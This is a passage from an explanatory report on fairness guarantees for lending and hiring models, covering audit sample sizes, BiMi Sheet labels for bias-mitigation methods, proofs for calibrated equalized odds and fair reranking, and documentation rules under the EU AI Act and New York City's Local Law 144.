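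n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)) / (τ − α)²

Here τ is the gap the audit should be able to detect, α is the tolerance and p is the share of the sample from group 1. For an acceptance rate r, the variance σ² is r(1 − r). The value z₁ depends on the significance level (the chance of wrongly declaring a fair model unfair) and is 1.96 for a level of 5%. The value z₂ depends on the power (the chance of detecting the gap if it is τ) and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

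Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points, the tolerance is zero and both acceptance rates are near 50%. Each variance is then about 0.25. With equal numbers from both groups, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 3,140

Smaller gaps and unequal groups require more people:

| Gap to detect | Equal groups | Smaller group is 10% of the sample |
|---|---|---|
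| 0.10 | 785 | 2,180 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 8,720 |
| 0.02 | 19,600 | 54,500 |

The value 1.96 is for a test that checks for gaps in either direction, but Singh and colleagues describe a test in one direction. For that test, z₁ would be 1.645, and about 2,470 people would be enough to detect the 5-point gap. The auditor needs the fewest people when the number sampled from each group is proportional to that group's σ. If the acceptance rates are 50% and 10%, for example, the auditor should sample five people from the first group for every three from the second.

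Auditing equal opportunity usually requires a larger sample than auditing demographic parity, because it uses only people with a positive label. On US census data, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to audit true positive rates as demographic parity. The lender would need about 1,550 applicants, with the same mix of groups, to detect its equal opportunity gap of 0.10 with 80% power. With the 300 applicants in its table, it would miss the gap about three-quarters of the time.

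### Why finding no significant gap doesn't show fairness

A non-significant result can mean that the gap between groups is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. If an auditor tests 100 people from each group, and acceptance rates are near 50%, the test will miss a real gap of 0.10 about 71% of the time. A lender that treats a non-significant result as a pass can therefore improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people.

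The same caution applies to published results. Agarwal and colleagues report that threshold adjustment left disparities "statistically indistinguishable from zero", but their COMPAS test set had about 1,980 records, and a test on that many records would miss a demographic parity gap of 0.05 about 40% of the time. In Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, an average position had about 960 applicants who reported their race, roughly 86 of them Black. A test on such a sample has 80% power only for gaps of about 0.16 or more, so the positions without significant adverse impact weren't necessarily fair.

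The usual audit starts from the null hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance and rejects it only if the data contradict it. This suits an outside auditor who wants to avoid accusing a fair lender. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors might prefer the opposite null hypothesis, that the gap exceeds the tolerance, so that a model passes only if the data contradict it. The lender then checks whether an upper confidence bound on the gap is below the tolerance, as a Seldonian algorithm does. A small sample makes this test harder to pass.

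The tolerance has to be above zero, because no sample can prove that two rates are exactly equal. With a tolerance of 0.05, equal groups and acceptance rates near 50%, a test at the 5% level needs these numbers of people for an 80% chance of passing:

| True gap | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,430 |
| 0.02 | 6,870 |
| 0.04 | 61,800 |

A model with a gap of 0.04 is within the tolerance, but the lender would need a very large sample to show it. It may be easier to reduce the gap to 0.02 first, even with a heuristic method, and then test the new model on about 6,900 people.

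## How documentation should state a guarantee

A lender that has checked a method and tested its model still has to write down what it found, because regulators, customers and future developers will usually see only that document. Documents in existing formats rarely contain enough information to tell a guarantee from a heuristic.

### What a BiMi Sheet records

Researchers at Ghent University designed *BiMi Sheets* to document bias mitigation methods in a uniform way. Each sheet describes one version of one implementation, in six sections:

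- metadata, such as the version, the license and the original paper
- what the method does, for which tasks and kinds of data
- where it intervenes and which models it works with
- which fairness definitions and protected attributes it covers, and whether it guarantees fairness
- the programming language and software packages it needs
- the datasets on which people have tested it

Most sections combine short labels, which make methods easy to search and compare, with free text. For the guarantee there are three labels:

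| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fairness Guaranteed | The method can guarantee that a fairness constraint holds, often one that the user sets |
| Tunable Fairness Strength | The user can set how strongly the method favours fairness over other goals, such as accuracy |
| No Fairness Guarantee | The method has no formal guarantee and no setting for its strength |

Of the 24 sheets in the paper, 11 have the first label, 8 the second and 5 the third. The third label doesn't mean a method is bad. The Ghent researchers cite a finding that practitioners sometimes prefer a method that improves fairness without fully guaranteeing it.

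### What toolkit documentation leaves out

The Ghent researchers also searched the online documentation of 20 methods for the information that a sheet needs. This is what they found about fairness guarantees:

| Toolkit | Methods | Stated | Only an expert could deduce it | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairlearn | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| error-parity, fairret and OxonFair | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
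| Total | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

For three-quarters of the methods, an ordinary user couldn't tell from the documentation whether there was a guarantee. For 13 of the 20 methods, the documentation didn't make clear whether the method could handle more than two groups or several protected attributes at once. But the researchers could always find out whether a method changes the data, the training or the outputs.

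When the documentation doesn't mention a guarantee, there usually isn't one, but users can't rely on this. Four of the five methods in the last column are labeled "No Fairness Guarantee", while the fifth, Optimized Preprocessing, is labeled "Fairness Guaranteed".

### Calibrated equalized odds

Calibrated equalized odds is one of the five methods with no information about a guarantee, and its name suggests a stronger result than the method provides. According to its AIF360 page, it changes a model's outputs "with an equalized odds objective" and requires exactly two groups. AIF360 gives no limit on the gap that can remain between the groups.

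The name is misleading because calibration and equalized odds are almost always incompatible. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, gives a simple proof of this earlier result. If the two groups would repay at different rates, only a perfect model can satisfy both requirements. The method therefore keeps the scores calibrated and equalises only one error rate, or one weighted combination of two error rates.

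Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated in both groups, and good borrowers have an average score of 0.75 in group 1 and 0.66 in group 2. The generalized false negative rate is how far good borrowers' scores fall below 1 on average, so it is 0.25 in group 1 and 0.34 in group 2. The method equalises these rates by making group 1's scores less informative. It picks 60% of the group at random and replaces their scores with 0.60, the share of group 1 that would repay. This raises group 1's rate to 0.34 and keeps its scores calibrated.

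The gap in the other error rate, the generalized false positive rate, grows from 0.15 to 0.28. This rate is the average score of people who would default.

The effect on decisions can be worse. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, it now approves everyone in group 1 who received a score of 0.60. Group 1's true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.92 while group 2's stays at 0.70, so the equal opportunity gap grows from 0.10 to 0.22. This may help explain why the method left larger gaps than ordinary equalized odds post-processing in the FaiREE experiments.

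Pleiss and colleagues prove that their method equalises the chosen rate, provided that the scores are calibrated within each group and a solution exists. In the example, no solution would exist if group 2's rate were above 0.40, the highest rate that calibrated scores can give group 1. Pleiss and colleagues also expect most practitioners to object to a method that withholds information about people at random.

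*BiMi Sheets* labels one method "No Fairness Guarantee" and notes that it did not seem to improve fairness on the Adult dataset. The note would be more useful if it named the fairness measure, because the method can narrow one fairness gap while widening another.

### Testing the three labels

The labels don't always match what researchers have proved:

| Method | Label | Proved result |
|---|---|---|
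| Calibrated equalized odds | No Fairness Guarantee | One error rate of the scores matches, for calibrated scores and a known distribution |
| Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer | Fairness Guaranteed | The chosen rates match, for a known distribution |
| Reweighing | No Fairness Guarantee | Group and label are independent in the weighted data |
| Optimized Preprocessing | Fairness Guaranteed | A limit on the disparity in the changed data |
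| Deterministic reranking, greedy | Fairness Guaranteed | Minimum representation with up to three groups |
| Deterministic reranking, constrained | Fairness Guaranteed | Minimum representation with any number of groups |

The first two methods have opposite labels, although both have theorems that assume a known distribution. Reweighing and Optimized Preprocessing also have opposite labels, although both results concern the data, not a model's predictions. Celis and colleagues' meta-algorithm has a theorem too, but its label is "Tunable Fairness Strength".

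*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) presents the reranking methods, which were developed for LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. The user chooses a share for each group. At every point in the list, each group should have at least its share of the results so far, rounded down to a whole number of people. Geyik and colleagues prove that all four versions of the method achieve this with up to three groups, as long as each group has enough candidates.

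The greedy version can fail with four or more groups. Suppose the shares are 21%, 21%, 29% and 29%. The greedy version may fill the first six places with two people from each of the first two groups and one from each of the others. The top seven should include two people from each of the last two groups, but only one place remains. LinkedIn used this version for gender, where the proof applies. The conservative and relaxed versions never failed in simulations with up to ten groups, but Geyik and colleagues couldn't prove they never would.

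All four versions have the label "Fairness Guaranteed", explained as keeping each group's share between a minimum and a maximum. Even for the constrained version, the theorem covers only the minimum. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33% and the two best candidates are from the first group, the constrained version can rank them first and second, although the maximum allows only one candidate from that group in the top two. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) uses the constrained version in its experiments because it is the only one with a proof for many groups, a difference that the labels don't show.

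Even a correct "Fairness Guaranteed" label would leave out the failure probability, sample size, population and assumptions. The label would fit both FaiREE's finite-sample guarantee and the asymptotic guarantee of modification with bias scores, although only FaiREE's holds at the lender's actual sample size.

The free text can add details that the label omits. For Optimized Preprocessing, the Ghent researchers explain that the guarantee applies to the dataset, not to the model's outcome. For Fairlearn's version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, they write that the gap between two groups will be at most twice the chosen bound. They don't mention that this limit applies to the training data or that it doesn't account for solver error.

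One sheet from *BiMi sheets for bias mitigation methods* (Defrance, Buyl and colleagues, 2024) also wrongly describes the disparate impact remover as changing the labels, when it changes the inputs. Defrance, Buyl and colleagues planned to ask each method's authors for feedback on its sheet, which could catch such mistakes.

### Model cards and FactSheets

BiMi Sheets document bias mitigation methods, whereas older formats document what developers build with those methods. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face now includes them in its pages. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, the protected attributes it can take into account, its performance, its training and evaluation data, and its limitations.

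IBM researchers proposed FactSheets the same year for whole AI services, which may combine several models. FactSheets are much longer because they also cover explainability and security. The researchers based them on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard.

Both formats suit a fairness guarantee better than a label on a method, because a guarantee from a test applies only to the model and population tested. A developer could state the tolerance under performance and the assumptions under limitations, but nothing in this list of contents prompts them to. A model card that reports a measured gap of 0.03 can look the same whether the developer tested the model on 100 people or 100,000.

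### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine the data for possible biases, to take measures against them, and to formulate assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including:

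- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts
- the characteristics of the test data
- dated and signed test reports

This comes closer than the documentation formats to requiring the conditions of a guarantee. A provider whose method has a theorem could reasonably list the theorem's conditions among the assumptions. But the Act doesn't require a tolerance or a failure probability, and a provider can complete the documentation for a purely heuristic method without stating that the method has no proof.

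These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A lender that writes its documentation now therefore has no complete set of official standards to follow.

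The amendments also make it easier to check a guarantee. Most tests require data on who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require a margin for sampling error.

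The audit can also use data pooled from several employers, and the city's rules let an employer rely on such an audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer, with 1% of the applicants, selects 50% of one group and 30% of another, an impact ratio of 0.60. The other employers together select 50% and 46%, a ratio of 0.92. Adding the one employer's data lowers the pooled ratio only from 0.920 to 0.917. Pooling hid adverse impact in the same way in the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

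International standards deal mainly with process. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression, and IEEE 7003-2024 describes how to identify and record bias throughout a system's life. A company can follow either standard with heuristic methods alone, so following one isn't evidence of a fairness guarantee.

### Two model statements

Suppose two lenders train their models with the same tunable fairness penalty. Both would have the label "Tunable Fairness Strength" in a BiMi Sheet, but only one can state a guarantee, because it tested its finished model on new applicants and the other did not.

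| | Lender A: guarantee | Lender B: heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's approval rates for women and men differ by at most 0.06 | A training penalty reduced the difference in approval rates in one test. No proof limits the difference among future applicants |
| Metric | Demographic parity gap in the model's decisions | Demographic parity gap in the model's decisions |
| Groups | Women and men, as stated on the application form. Race, age, combinations and people who didn't state their sex are not covered | Women and men, as stated on the application form. The lender didn't measure other groups |
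| Tolerance | 0.06, chosen before the test | None |
| Failure probability | A model with a true gap above 0.06 would pass the test at most 5% of the time | None |
| Data | 5,000 women and 5,000 men, drawn at random from online applicants in January–June 2026 and new to the model. It approved 43% of the women and 46% of the men | 300 women and 300 men from the same months. The gap fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but the lender also used these people to choose among 20 penalty strengths, so 0.06 is probably too low |
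| Basis | Hoeffding's inequality, in a single test of the finished model. Upper bound on the gap: 0.055 | Comparison with an ordinary model on the same people |
| Assumptions | Applicants are independent of each other, future applicants come from the same population, and the records of sex are correct | The improvement carries over to future applicants, which the lender hasn't tested |
| What voids it | A new model, threshold or input; a new loan product or sales channel; a clear change in who applies; staff overriding the model's decisions | Any of the same changes makes the result out of date |
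| Monitoring | Each quarter, the lender measures the gap among 5,000 new applicants of each sex and investigates if it is above 0.05 | Each quarter, the lender publishes the gap and the number of applicants |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, unless a new test on new applicants succeeds | 30 June 2027, or earlier if a quarterly gap is above 0.14 |

Lender A's monitoring limit of 0.05 is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If the true gap stays at 0.03, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of quarters. If the true gap rises to 0.06, the lender will detect the increase in about 84% of quarters. With a limit of 0.06, the lender would have fewer false alarms but would miss that increase half the time.

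Lender B's measured gap fell from 0.14 to 0.06, a larger improvement than many published methods achieve. But even if the 600 people had been new to the model, the upper bound on the gap would have been 0.16, higher than the original measured gap. To offer a guarantee, Lender B could keep its training method and test the finished model on about 1,900 new applicants of each sex. If it again measured a gap of 0.06, it could state a tolerance of 0.10 with the same failure probability as Lender A.
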